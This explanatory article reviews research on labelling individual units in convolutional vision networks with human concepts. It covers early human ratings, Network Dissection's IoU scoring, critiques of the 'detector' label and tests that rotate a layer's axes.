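# Labelling single units in vision networks with human concepts, and how this led to mechanistic interpretability

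## What is a unit in a vision network, and why look for a concept in it?

A convolutional neural network is a computer model that learns to recognise images from labelled examples. People choose its overall structure, but training sets the millions of numbers inside it, and nobody decides in advance what any one part will respond to. From 2014 on, researchers examined single components of these networks and found that they often respond to things a person can name, such as lamps, trees, airplanes or the colour red. Finding and labelling these components became one of the sources of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a trained network does from the computations inside it.

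Researchers look for concepts in units partly because they can learn very little from a test score about how a network reaches its answers. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) points out that networks with good accuracy can have quite different sensitivities to shape, texture or small disturbances of the image. A network that recognises bedrooms by the bed and one that recognises them by the wallpaper might get the same test score but fail on different photographs.

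### Layers, units and directions

An image enters the network as a grid of pixel values. The first convolutional layer holds a set of filters, each a small grid of learned weights, and each filter is one unit. The network lays a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, adds up the products, then moves the filter along and repeats. A high sum means the patch resembles the pattern in the weights, and the network usually sets negative sums to zero. The results, arranged by position, form the filter's activation map, which shows roughly where in the image the pattern occurs.

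The next layer repeats the procedure on the stack of maps from the layer below, so its filters can respond to combinations of simpler patterns. Pooling steps between some layers shrink the maps by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The layers towards the end are fully connected. They have no positions, and each unit (here also called a neuron) gives a single number per image. The last layer has one unit for each category the network can assign.

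Most of the early studies used AlexNet, a network from 2012. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) describe its architecture in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. The first layer has 96 filters of 11 by 11 pixels, and the fifth and last convolutional layer has 256 filters. Two fully connected layers of 4,096 units each come next, followed by the output. After pooling, each of the 256 units in the fifth layer has a map of only 6 by 6 values.

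At one position in that fifth layer, the 256 units give 256 numbers, which we can treat as the coordinates of a point in a 256-dimensional space with one axis per unit. A direction in this space is a weighted combination of units, such as 0.6 times unit 12 plus 0.8 times unit 40, and the activation along it is that weighted sum. A single unit is the direction with one weight of 1 and all the others 0. The next layer also computes weighted sums, so it could use information along a direction that combines several units as easily as information in a single unit.

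Researchers can also intervene on a unit by ablating it, which means forcing its output to zero to see what changes. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) used ablation to measure what single units contribute to classification.

### One unit per thing, or many

Whether it is worth looking for a concept in a single unit depends on how the network stores what it has learned. Long before AlexNet, *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) described two basic options. A local representation uses one computing element for each entity. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many elements, and each element helps represent many entities.

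Their main argument for distributed codes was generalisation. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. If "chimpanzee" is a pattern over many units, learning this changes the connections from those units. Because "gorilla" is a similar pattern, the network also becomes more likely to infer that gorillas like onions. If each ape has its own unit instead, the fact doesn't carry over unless the designer adds another mechanism. The advantage of a local code is that it is easier to understand, because its physical structure mirrors the structure of the knowledge.

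Neuroscientists call the extreme local case a "grandmother cell", a neuron that responds to one's grandmother and to nothing else. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, traces the name to a joke that Jerome Lettvin told in a 1969 lecture at MIT, about a surgeon who cuts out the cells that encode a patient's mother. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) came closest to finding a real one in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, using electrodes in eight epilepsy patients. One unit in a patient's hippocampus fired at all seven pictures that showed the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself, and weakly or not at all at the other 80 pictures. They declined to conclude that one cell represents one person, partly because some cells responded to two people. They had also shown each patient only about 90 pictures in a half-hour session, and finding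 one that activates a given cell in so small a sample suggests that the cell responds to other things as well.

Face cells in macaque monkeys are a good example of distributed coding. Chang and Tsao (2017), in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, treated each face as a point in a space of many dimensions (50, according to the Simons Foundation's *Face Recognition Relies on Surprisingly Simple Code* (2017)) and found that a cell's firing rate is proportional to the face's position along a single axis of that space. To confirm this, they built faces that look drastically different but draw identical responses from a given cell. Identifying a face therefore takes the combined responses of many cells. More recently, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, report that a cell's axis changes about a tenth of a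 second after a face appears, which complicates this account somewhat.

*Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (Agrawal, Girshick and Malik, 2014) measured how close units in AlexNet come to being grandmother cells. A grandmother cell for cats would fire strongly at all cats and at nothing else, so it would have high precision (most of what sets it off is cats) and high recall (most cats set it off). The paper scored each of the 256 units in the fifth layer against 20 classes of object, and found units that came close for only a few classes, such as bicycles, people, cars and cats. It also measured how many units a simple linear classifier needs to reach 90 percent of the performance it gets from all 256. The classifier needed 15 units for people, 20 for cats, 100 for cows and for sofas, and around 30 to 40 for most classes. The layer therefore seems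 to represent most classes across many units, though a few units come close to representing a class on their own.

### Object detectors in a network trained on scenes

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (ICLR 2015), Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) trained a network to classify scenes instead of objects. It is hard to predict what the inner layers of an object-recognition network should contain, because an object can be divided into parts in many ways that work equally well for recognition. Scenes are easier to reason about, since a bedroom consists largely of a bed, a lamp, walls and so on. If units for beds and lamps appeared in a network trained only on scene labels, there would be little doubt that it had learned to detect those objects.

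They compared two networks with the AlexNet architecture. One was trained on 1.3 million ImageNet pictures in 1,000 object categories, the other on 2.4 million pictures from the Places collection in 205 scene categories. A first hint came from simplifying pictures that the scene network classified correctly. Using images in which people had outlined every object, they deleted one object at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal lowered the correct scene's score least, until the network got the scene wrong. The bed remained in 87 percent of the simplified bedroom pictures, and the bookcase in 96 percent of the bookstore pictures.

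To study the units, they then ran about 200,000 images through each network, roughly half scenes and half objects, and kept the images that activated each unit most. To find which part of an image was responsible, they made about 5,000 copies of it, each with a small patch covered in a different place, and recorded how much the unit's activation changed. They averaged these changes over the top images to find how much of an image the unit responds to in practice. For the scene network's last convolutional layer, after pooling, this was a square about 72 pixels wide, although the network's connections would allow 195. They could then crop each image to the region that activated the unit.

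Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, looked at the 60 top image regions for each unit and described their common theme in their own words. They marked the images that did not fit the theme and assigned it to one of six categories: simple elements and colours, materials and textures, regions and surfaces, object parts, objects, or scenes. As a check, workers also had to reject three planted images with strongly negative scores for the unit before they could submit. A unit's precision was the share of images that fitted its label. The analysis of themes included only units with precision above 75 percent (more than 45 of the 60 images), which was around 60 percent of the units in each layer.

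Among these, the early layers of both networks had more units for simple elements and colours, and the later layers had more for objects and scenes. The object-trained network had more units for object parts, while the scene-trained network, surprisingly, had more for whole objects, although it was trained without object labels. In the scene-trained network's last convolutional layer, 15 units responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, each of the six to a different type of lamp. The same layer of the object-trained network had 15 units for dogs, which is unsurprising because ImageNet contains many animals.

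How often an object occurs partly explains how many units detect it, but its usefulness for recognizing scenes explains more. The number of units for an object correlated at 0.54 with how often it occurs in scene photographs, and at 0.84 with the number of scene categories for which it is the most informative object. The second correlation is probably the most interesting number in the paper, because it links the labels to the task the network was learning. However, 115 of the 256 units did not detect objects, and Zhou and colleagues could not rule out that textures or parts also contribute to the network's performance.

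The 75 percent criterion for calling a unit a detector is based only on the images that activate it most. Agrawal and colleagues had already pointed out that if a unit's ten strongest images are all cats, we still don't know how it responds to other cats. Gale and colleagues later gave an example from a fully connected layer of AlexNet. Of the 60 images that most activated one unit, 59 showed monarch butterflies, a precision of 0.98. But the collection held 1,241 monarch images, spread over the whole range of activations, and 72 of them produced an activation of exactly zero. When Gale and colleagues lowered the threshold to the level that best balanced hits and false alarms, over 99 percent of the images above it showed something other than monarchs.

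That last figure sounds worse than it is, because only about one image in 580 showed a monarch. Even a unit that exceeded its threshold for just one in ten of the other images would give nearly sixty false alarms per butterfly. Low recall is also expected if several units divide a category between them, as the six lamp units do. And Zhou and colleagues checked units against the hand-drawn object outlines, where many located their objects well. Still, the criticism of the rating method seems right, because sixty top images can justify a name for what excites a unit most but can't show that the unit picks out the whole category.

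### The claim that random directions look just as meaningful

A more basic challenge was already in print. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, noted that anyone who inspects single units assumes that the axes of the space are special. Write $\phi(x)$ for the list of activations that a layer produces for image $x$. The usual way to inspect unit $i$ is to look for the images in some held-out set $\mathcal{I}$ that come closest to

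$$x' = \arg\max_{x \in \mathcal{I}} \langle \phi(x), e_i \rangle,$$

where $e_i$ is the axis of that unit and the angle brackets stand for the weighted sum. Szegedy and colleagues replaced $e_i$ with a random direction $v$ and looked at the top images again. They did this for a network trained on handwritten digits and for AlexNet. On the digits, one unit's top images shared a rounded lower stroke; a random direction's top images shared a loop at the lower left. With AlexNet, too, the rows of pictures seemed to have a common theme either way. They concluded that the meaning lies in the space as a whole and that the individual units have no privileged part in it.

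If that is correct, a label on a unit is accurate but arbitrary, because random mixtures of units could be labelled just as well. But the evidence was only a few rows of top images judged by eye, with no independent raters and no count of how many directions failed to show a theme, and people are good at finding a theme in a short row of pictures. Zhou and colleagues had raters but gave them no random directions to rate, so their result doesn't test the claim. The claim remained the default view until *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) rotated a layer's axes and counted how many labels remained.

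### Units, concepts and features

Some of the disagreement is about words. Zhou and colleagues use "unit" for a neuron and "feature" for its activation. Gale and colleagues use "feature" to mean a learned filter. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) uses "feature" for what a direction encodes, and a direction may involve many neurons.

A unit is a piece of the network that we can identify without knowing what it does. A concept is something people can name and mark in an image, such as "tree" or "wheel", and it exists whether or not any network has learned it. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, on one unit or along a direction, and there may be no word for it. Zhou and colleagues give the example of faces. We name the eyes, nose and mouth because of what they do for us, but the most useful way to divide a face into parts for recognition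 may be quite different.

Calling a unit a lamp detector implies that the unit represents one feature and that this feature matches the concept "lamp". Either claim can be wrong. For example, Gale and colleagues think their butterfly unit responds to an unknown feature that is more common in monarchs than in other categories. If so, "monarch butterfly" describes the images that activate the unit most strongly, but not the feature itself.

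## How does Network Dissection match a unit to a concept?

Bau and colleagues' 2017 method, Network Dissection, replaced the human raters with a calculation. It runs the network on images in which people have already marked where each concept appears, then measures how much the region where a unit is most active overlaps with the region marked for each concept. The unit gets the name of the concept with the greatest overlap, as long as that overlap exceeds a minimum. This makes it practical to label thousands of units. It also corrects a fault of the earlier ratings, which considered only the images that activated a unit most strongly and so couldn't show when the unit missed the concept. The overlap score falls both when the unit responds to something else and when it misses the concept.

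### The labelled images

The images on which researchers run units in order to label them form a probe dataset. Bau and colleagues put theirs together from five existing collections and named it Broden, for "broadly and densely labeled". Gale and colleagues give its size as 60,000 images. The concepts fall into six categories:

| Category | Source of the labels | Average images per concept | Concepts |
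| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objects | ADE and Pascal-Context | 491 | 584 |
| Scenes | ADE | 38 | 468 |
| Parts | ADE and Pascal-Part | 854 | 234 |
| Textures | Describable Textures Dataset | 140 | 47 |
| Materials | OpenSurfaces | 1,703 | 32 |
| Colours | computed from the pixels | 59,250 | 11 |

Bau and colleagues give the total as 1,197 concepts, but the rows add up to 1,376. They don't explain the difference. Perhaps some words belong to two categories and count only once in the total.

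Network Dissection merged the collections by combining synonyms, dropping distinctions such as "left" and "top", excluding 29 overly general words (such as "machine" for a car), and keeping only labels with at least ten images. One pixel can have several labels. If Pascal-Part marks a black pixel as "left front cat leg", the pixel counts as cat, leg and black. Scene and texture labels apply to the whole image, so a unit that responds to only one corner of every kitchen image will overlap poorly with "kitchen".

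Network Dissection can only label a unit with a concept that is in Broden. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer journal version of the work, gives "the corner of a room" as an example of a concept the method would miss. A unit that detects the legs of wooden stools might also go unlabelled, because it would cover too little of each chair to score well on "chair".

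### From an activation map to a score

The method first runs the network on every Broden image and records the activation $a_k$ of unit $k$ at every position. From these values it finds the threshold $T_k$ that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 percent of all positions in the dataset:

$$P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005.$$

Each unit has its own threshold, so units with generally small activations are on the same footing as units with large ones.

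The activation map is much coarser than the image. In the VGG-16 network, for example, the last convolutional layer produces maps of 14 by 14 values from images of 224 by 224 pixels, so each value corresponds to a square of 16 by 16 pixels. The method enlarges the map to the size of the labelled image by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps between neighbouring values with intermediate ones. The pixels where the enlarged map is at or above $T_k$ form the unit's mask, $M_k(x)$, for image $x$.

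If $L_c(x)$ is the set of pixels with the label $c$ in the same image, the score is the intersection over union (IoU) of the two regions:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}.$$

The vertical bars stand for the number of pixels. The method sums the intersections and unions over the images before dividing, so an image in which the unit is active but the concept is absent adds to the union and lowers the score. For each concept, the sums include only images with at least one label from the concept's category. Otherwise, a texture unit's score would fall whenever it was active on photographs without texture labels.

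Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04. If a unit passes for several concepts, they keep only the one with the highest IoU. To describe a whole layer, they count its unique detectors, which is the number of different concepts matched to at least one unit. If six units in a layer detect lamps, they count as six detectors but only one unique detector.

### What a score of 0.04 means

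Suppose a unit's mask covers 5,000 pixels in total, lamps cover 20,000, and 2,000 pixels belong to both. The union is 5,000 + 20,000 − 2,000 = 23,000, and the IoU is 2,000/23,000, or about 0.087. That is more than twice the cut-off, so Network Dissection labels the unit a lamp detector unless another concept scores higher. But only 40 percent of the unit's mask lies on lamps (the precision), and the mask covers 10 percent of the lamp pixels (the recall).

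If $p$ is the precision and $r$ the recall, the score follows from the two:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{1}{1/p + 1/r - 1}.$$

A score of 0.04 means that precision $p$ and recall $r$ satisfy $1/p + 1/r = 26$. A unit can reach this score with perfect precision and 4 percent recall, with perfect recall and 4 percent precision, or with both at about 8 percent.

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) objects that this cut-off is surprisingly low and that Bau and colleagues give no reason for it. He adds that even their best examples reach only about 0.3. The highest score on the project page is 0.293, for a unit labelled "train" in ResNet, a network with many more layers than AlexNet.

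The first complaint seems fair, although Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs leave the ranking of networks unchanged. The second doesn't account for how the size of the mask limits the score. The overlap between the mask and the concept can't be larger than the smaller of the two, and their union can't be smaller than the larger. If the mask covers 0.5 percent of the pixels and a concept covers 5 percent, the IoU can't exceed 0.5/5 = 0.1, even if every pixel of the mask lies on the concept. A concept that covers more than 12.5 percent of the pixels can't reach 0.04. These limits are approximate, because the images that count for a given concept may contain more or less than their share of the unit's mask. A score of 0.09 is therefore close to the maximum for something large and common, but mediocre for something small and rare.

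This also explains why a unit's label can change with the threshold. Zhou and colleagues varied the share of positions in the mask from 0.25 to 4 percent. With larger masks, more units got colour and texture labels. At 0.5 percent, one unit was a painting detector and another a horse detector, but at looser thresholds the best label for both was "brown". This is because a large mask can overlap well only with a large region, such as everything brown in the dataset. With masks below 0.5 percent, some objects disappeared from the list. They chose 0.5 percent because it brings out the specific labels. Both units do respond to brown things to some extent, so "brown" isn't wrong, but it describes their weaker responses.

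A unit could also match a concept by chance. Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023) point out in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* that Network Dissection often reports small scores and has no significance test. If a mask covering 0.5 percent of the pixels were unrelated to a concept, its IoU would on average be below 0.005, whatever the size of the concept. The cut-off is at least eight times that. However, the method picks the best match from more than a thousand concepts, and some concepts appear in as few as ten images, where a coincidence is much more likely. A significance test would be useful for those.

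IoU has held up fairly well as a measure. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, compared 18 ways of scoring a label. In one test they deleted half of a concept's labels at random, and in another they added as many false labels as there were true ones. A sound score should fall in both cases. IoU fell for 94 percent of units in the first test and for nearly all in the second. The share of a unit's top images that show the concept, which the raters of 2014 had measured, never fell in the second test. For example, if a unit responds only to cats and dogs, all its top images show animals, so "animal" and "pet" both get a perfect score on that measure. IoU is lower for "animal" because the unit misses the other animals. Only five of the 18 measures passed both tests.

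Oikarinen and colleagues also scored labels for units whose correct label they knew. IoU did somewhat worse on these units than plain correlation between activations and labels. They think this is because a threshold throws away the difference between strong and weak activations.

### Whether people accept the labels

Bau and colleagues checked their labels on an AlexNet trained on scenes. They began with short descriptions that people had written for each unit after seeing its top image patches, and kept only the units whose description other raters accepted. Workers then saw 15 images with a unit's most active patches highlighted, and voted on whether a word or phrase described most of the patches. They didn't know whether the phrase came from a person or from Network Dissection.

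| Convolutional layer | Units that people could describe | Human phrases rated descriptive | Network Dissection labels rated descriptive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The automatic labels are worst in the first layer, where Broden's colours and textures fit only a minority of the units, and come closest to human phrases in the fifth. Zhou and colleagues report that, in the fifth layer, workers approved 86 percent of the labels for scenes and 75 percent of those for objects, but only 39 percent of those for textures. Workers approved 96 percent of the human phrases for the texture units, so these units have a recognisable theme, but the method often picks the wrong word for it. Some of the mistakes are near misses. For example, the method labelled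 one unit in the fourth layer "crosswalk", while people had written "horizontal lines".

The results are probably somewhat too favorable, because the check left out every unit that people had found hard to describe. The workers also saw only the strongest patches, so their votes measure how well the name fits those patches but not how often the unit misses the concept.

### Comparing layers, architectures and training tasks

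Because the method is automatic, Bau and colleagues could compare many networks by counting the unique detectors in each. In AlexNet, colours and textures dominate the first two layers, while objects and parts become common in the fifth. This agrees with what raters found in 2014. Of the 57 units that people could describe in the first layer, 36 detected colours and 19 detected textures. Of the 194 they could describe in the fifth layer, 114 detected objects.

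In the journal version, ResNet has the most unique detectors in its last convolutional layer, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained on the scenes in Places have more unique detectors than networks trained on the objects in ImageNet. Bau and colleagues suggest that deeper architectures allow more interpretable units, and that training on scenes encourages object detectors because each scene contains several objects.

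I would be tempted to read this as a ranking of how understandable the networks are, but it depends a great deal on size.

 

Zhou, Bau and Torralba, in *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, counted the object detectors in two of the architectures:

| Network | Trained on | Units that detect an object | Different objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 49 | 21 |
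| AlexNet | Places | 81 | 40 |
| ResNet | ImageNet | 858 | 75 |
| ResNet | Places | 774 | 84 |

ResNet's last convolutional layer has 2,048 units, eight times as many as AlexNet's, but in the networks trained on Places it detects only about twice as many kinds of object. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that counting unique detectors may favour large networks. When they divide that count by the number of units, VGG ranks first.

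Freiesleben also objects that only a small fraction of ResNet's units score above 0.04 for any concept. In the Places network, however, 774 of 2,048 units (38 percent) do so for objects alone. His objection that many units share a label is stronger. Up to 37 ResNet units are labelled "airplane", and a label shared that widely gives little information about what distinguishes any one of them.

To study size more directly, Bau and colleagues widened AlexNet's fifth layer from 256 units to 768. They also removed the fully connected layers and passed the average of each activation map straight to the output. The new network had many more detectors and detected more distinct concepts, with accuracy within half a percentage point of the original. The extra units are probably the main cause, although the change to the later layers could have contributed. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048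 units, didn't add many new concepts. Bau and colleagues suggest that either AlexNet can't separate any more concepts or no more of them are useful for recognising scenes.

The training task also affects which detectors appear. Self-supervised networks learn from tasks that need no human labels, such as colouring a grey photograph, reassembling a scrambled image or predicting the sound that goes with a video frame. Bau and colleagues tested ten such networks, all based on AlexNet, and found many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. The colouring network, which receives only grey images, had almost no colour detectors, while the sound network had some detectors for people and cars. These are small networks from 2017 or earlier, so the result may not hold for later self-supervised models. Object detectors don't seem to require human category labels, though, since many appeared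 when Zhou and colleagues trained a network to write captions.

Networks trained from different random starting weights had similar numbers of detectors. Training without dropout, which randomly switches units off, produced more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations, considerably reduced the number of detectors, perhaps because it lets a network rotate the axes of its internal representation more easily.

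Networks with more object detectors also tended to do better when researchers reused their last convolutional layer to classify other image datasets. But the supervised and self-supervised networks form two separate clusters, so much of the correlation may come from the difference between the two groups.

Researchers can also repeat the dissection while a network is learning. In the scene-trained AlexNet, object and part detectors began to appear after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each. Some units changed their label during training, and one detected roads before it detected cars. When Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and trained it further on scenes, 139 of the 256 units in the fifth layer kept their concept. Of the 117 that changed, 109 moved to a concept with a similar shape, texture, colour or type of object. One unit that had detected white dogs came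 to detect waterfalls.

### The 2020 version and its airplane unit

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* replaces the hand-made labels with a segmentation model, a network trained to assign every pixel to a category. This lets researchers use unlabelled images, including ones generated by another network. The mask now covers the top 1 percent of activations instead of the top 0.5 percent. The list of concepts grows to 1,825, but most of the new ones are less interesting than this total suggests, because the list counts the top, bottom, left and right half of each of 335 kinds of object as separate parts. The cut-off is still 0.04.

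Scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable, because doubling the mask size raises the maximum score for a concept that covers 5 percent of the pixels from 0.1 to 0.2. Scores also depend on the source of the labels. The segmentation model makes mistakes, and its average IoU for objects is only 23.4 percent. The train unit's 0.29 looks better by comparison, although it was one of the best examples and the segmentation model's average includes hundreds of objects. Recent work that uses IoU has the same problem. In one comparison in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025), the average score was 0.077 with human labels and between 0.193 and 0.269 with segmentation models.

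The 2020 study applied the new version to a VGG-16 trained on 365 kinds of scene. The 512 units in its last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Unit 150 matched airplanes with an IoU of 9.0 percent. The training labels included airfields, hangars and runways but not airplanes, and pictures of those scenes don't always contain an airplane.

As a further check, the study used unit 150 to classify ImageNet pictures, which the network had never seen. A picture counted as an airplane if the unit's highest activation exceeded 23.4. The balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on airplanes and the accuracy on everything else, was 85.6 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This is good evidence that the unit responds to airplanes in general and not only to the airports in the network's training set. The result looks much better than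 an IoU of 9 percent, partly because the unit only has to respond somewhere in the picture and doesn't have to cover the airplane.

But balanced accuracy gives airplanes and everything else equal weight, and airplanes make up only two of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Suppose the unit correctly classifies 85.6 percent of each group. Among 100,000 pictures with 200 airplanes, it would pick out 171 of the airplanes and about 14,400 other pictures, so nearly 99 percent of the pictures it picked out would not be airplanes.

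### When a unit deserves to be called a detector

Gale and colleagues base much of their critique on numbers like these. They counted hits, misses and false alarms over whole images for units in AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, and concluded that the networks have no object detectors in their hidden layers.

Their main example is again the monarch butterfly unit, fc6.1199, in AlexNet's first fully connected layer. At the 60-image threshold that gives it a precision of 0.98, its recall is about 5 percent. The low recall is mostly due to the threshold. Sixty images can include at most 60 of the 1,241 monarchs, so even a perfect unit would have a recall of 4.8 percent.

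A better measure is the percentage of monarch images that rank above all non-monarch images when we sort by activation. The best unit found by this measure, a different monarch unit in the next layer, scored only 8 percent, whereas a grandmother cell would score 100 percent.

The unit's very high share of false alarms comes mostly from the rarity of monarchs in the collection. If half of the images showed monarchs, most of the images the unit picked out at the same threshold would show them too.

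They also examined units that Network Dissection had labelled "bus", using 100,000 ImageNet pictures of which 300 showed buses. For each of three networks, they plotted the unit with the highest IoU for buses:

| Network | Trained on | IoU for "bus" | Mean activation, buses | Mean activation, other images | Buses among the top 100 images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16 | Places | 0.15 | 131.9 | 16.1 | 45 |
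| GoogLeNet | Places | 0.17 | 41.0 | 11.8 | 27 |
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 0.11 | 72.5 | 22.8 | 0 |

A random set of 100 images would contain 0.3 buses on average, so 45 and 27 are very high counts for the first two units, even though most of their top images show something else. The third unit's strongest responses are all to other things, and such units aren't rare. Of the 25 units in that network with the label "bus", eight had no bus among their top 100 images, while a unit with an IoU of only 0.08 had 58. The label is still informative, because buses activate these units more than other images do on average, but for several of them it's a poor description of what they respond to most.

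Gale and colleagues took these labels and scores from earlier work and did not rerun Network Dissection. Their test uses ImageNet pictures instead of Broden and scores whole images instead of pixels, so their results don't show that the IoU scores were wrong. A unit might overlap well with buses in Broden's street scenes but respond even more strongly to something that is common in ImageNet and rare in Broden. That would seriously limit the label's use on new images.

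They say themselves that how much selectivity a detector needs is partly a matter of terminology. At one extreme, the word could mean a unit that separates a category perfectly. A more moderate standard would require more hits than either misses or false alarms, so precision and recall must both exceed 50 percent. Applied to pixels, this standard requires an IoU of more than one third by the formula above, and even the train unit falls short at 0.293. The cut-off of 0.04 is far more lenient. "Detector" is a strong word for the units that pass it, since passing shows only a measurable association with a concept.

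## Would any direction in a layer be as interpretable as a unit?

Szegedy and colleagues had concluded from a few rows of top images that random directions are as meaningful as units. In 2017, Bau and colleagues checked this with a count, which Network Dissection made possible.

Network Dissection considered two explanations for interpretable units. One is that most directions in a layer's representation space match a concept, so a unit is no more meaningful than nearly any mixture of units. The other is that such directions are unusual, and training settles on axes that line up with them. Replacing the units with other axes in the same space can distinguish the two explanations. If most directions are interpretable, the new axes should match different concepts but roughly as many of them. If the original axes are special, the number of matches should fall.

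### Rotating the fifth layer of AlexNet

The test used the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes. The activations of its 256 units at one position of an image $x$ form a list, $f(x)$. Bau and colleagues multiplied this list by a random rotation matrix $Q$, which gives 256 new numbers, each a weighted sum of all the old ones. A rotation changes the axes but preserves every distance and angle between points. To make all rotations equally likely, they filled a 256 by 256 matrix with normally distributed random numbers and made its columns perpendicular and of length 1. They then dissected each new axis as if it were a unit.

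The rotated layer had 80 percent fewer unique detectors than the original. We would expect this if the concepts lie on or near single units. The squares of the 256 weights in a rotated axis add up to 1, so a typical weight is about 1/16. If one unit responds strongly to lamps, a rotated axis typically receives about a sixteenth of that response, mixed with contributions from the 255 other units.

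Bau and colleagues also tried partial rotations. Any rotation in 256 dimensions consists of 128 rotations, each in its own plane, and $Q^\alpha$ turns each plane by a fraction $\alpha$ of its full angle. The number of unique detectors fell as $\alpha$ rose from 0 (no rotation) to 1 (the full rotation). Zhou and colleagues later repeated the full rotation ten times on two AlexNets, one trained on a newer set of scenes and the other on ImageNet. Both networks lost many of their labels, and the scene network, which had more to begin with, lost more.

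Lost information can't explain the fall. Write the whole network as $g(f(x))$, where $g$ stands for all the layers after the fifth. The transpose $Q^T$ undoes the rotation, so if we define new upper layers by $g'(r) = g(Q^T r)$, then

$$g'(Qf(x)) = g(Q^T Q f(x)) = g(f(x)),$$

and the network with the rotated layer gives the same answer for every image. Zhou and colleagues also checked whether a network can learn from rotated activations. They froze the layers up to the pooling step after the fifth layer, reset the fully connected layers and trained those again. Accuracy, initially 50.3 percent, rose to 51.9 percent without a rotation and to 51.7 percent with one. This isn't surprising, since the first fully connected layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, and its weights can absorb the rotation. Two networks can therefore be equally accurate although one has five times as many unique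 detectors as the other.

### Why the top images gave a different answer

Szegedy and colleagues looked only at the few images with the highest activation along a direction, whereas IoU depends on the whole probe dataset. The top images for any direction have something in common in the layer's space, and images that are similar there often look alike to people too. A random direction can therefore have consistent top images without tracking a concept across the rest of the dataset. This is especially likely with handwritten digits, because there are only ten kinds. For one of the random directions, every top image shown was a 2. Szegedy and colleagues noted that this kind of analysis doesn't explain what happens on other inputs.

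For each of five concepts, Zhou and colleagues compared the best unit with the best axis of a rotated layer. For most of the concepts, the unit had both the higher IoU and the more convincing top patches. But the best rotated axis for heads also had highly consistent top patches, and that it was a poorer match was clear only from its lower IoU over the whole dataset.

Most of the contradiction therefore seems to come from how interpretability is measured. Showing raters the top images from units and from rotated axes, without telling them which is which, would test this directly.

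Counting labels can exaggerate a fall in overlap with concepts, because a unit loses its label as soon as its IoU drops to the cut-off of 0.04. If a rotation lowered a hundred scores from 0.05 to 0.035, all hundred labels would disappear, though the scores fell by only 30 percent. So the 80 percent fall in the count doesn't mean that overlap fell by 80 percent. The limits of Broden's word list matter less here, since the same list applies to the units and the rotated axes.

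### Why training might favour the axes

The upper layers can work equally well with rotated axes, but training still settles on particular ones. The usual explanation is that some of the network's functions act on one unit at a time. The most common is ReLU, $\max(t, 0)$, which sets a unit's negative sums to zero. Suppose two units have the sums (1, −1). ReLU turns these into (1, 0). If we first rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same point has the coordinates (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The result depends on which axes ReLU acts along. Max pooling also depends on the axes, because it takes the largest values within each unit's map. The rotation in the 2017 test avoids the problem because $g'$ rotates back before it does anything else, but a network in training can't exchange its axes so freely.

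*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls the axes of such a layer a privileged basis, meaning that the layer's structure favors features that align with them. Word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, don't have a privileged basis, because nothing distinguishes an axis from any other direction. Even in layers that do have one, features often don't align with the axes.

*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tested this explanation by changing the activation functions. The new functions gave networks a privileged basis that differed from the units, and after training the activations clustered only around the new basis. This is good evidence that the activation functions determine which directions are special, although clustering alone doesn't show that people could name what a direction represents.

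In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) tested whether the choice of axes affects accuracy. They trained 180 networks to sort small images from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten categories. They also trained each network to either match or avoid a reference network's axes at one layer. At every layer, the networks that matched the reference were significantly more accurate, and the gap was wider in deeper layers. They take this as evidence that certain axes help a network that uses functions like ReLU.

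I would not put too much weight on this result. The alignment measure, from *Soft Matching Distance* (2023), reflects what the whole layer represents as well as what single units do. A network kept from matching the reference may lose useful information along with useful axes, and a network that matches it may simply benefit from copying a good solution.

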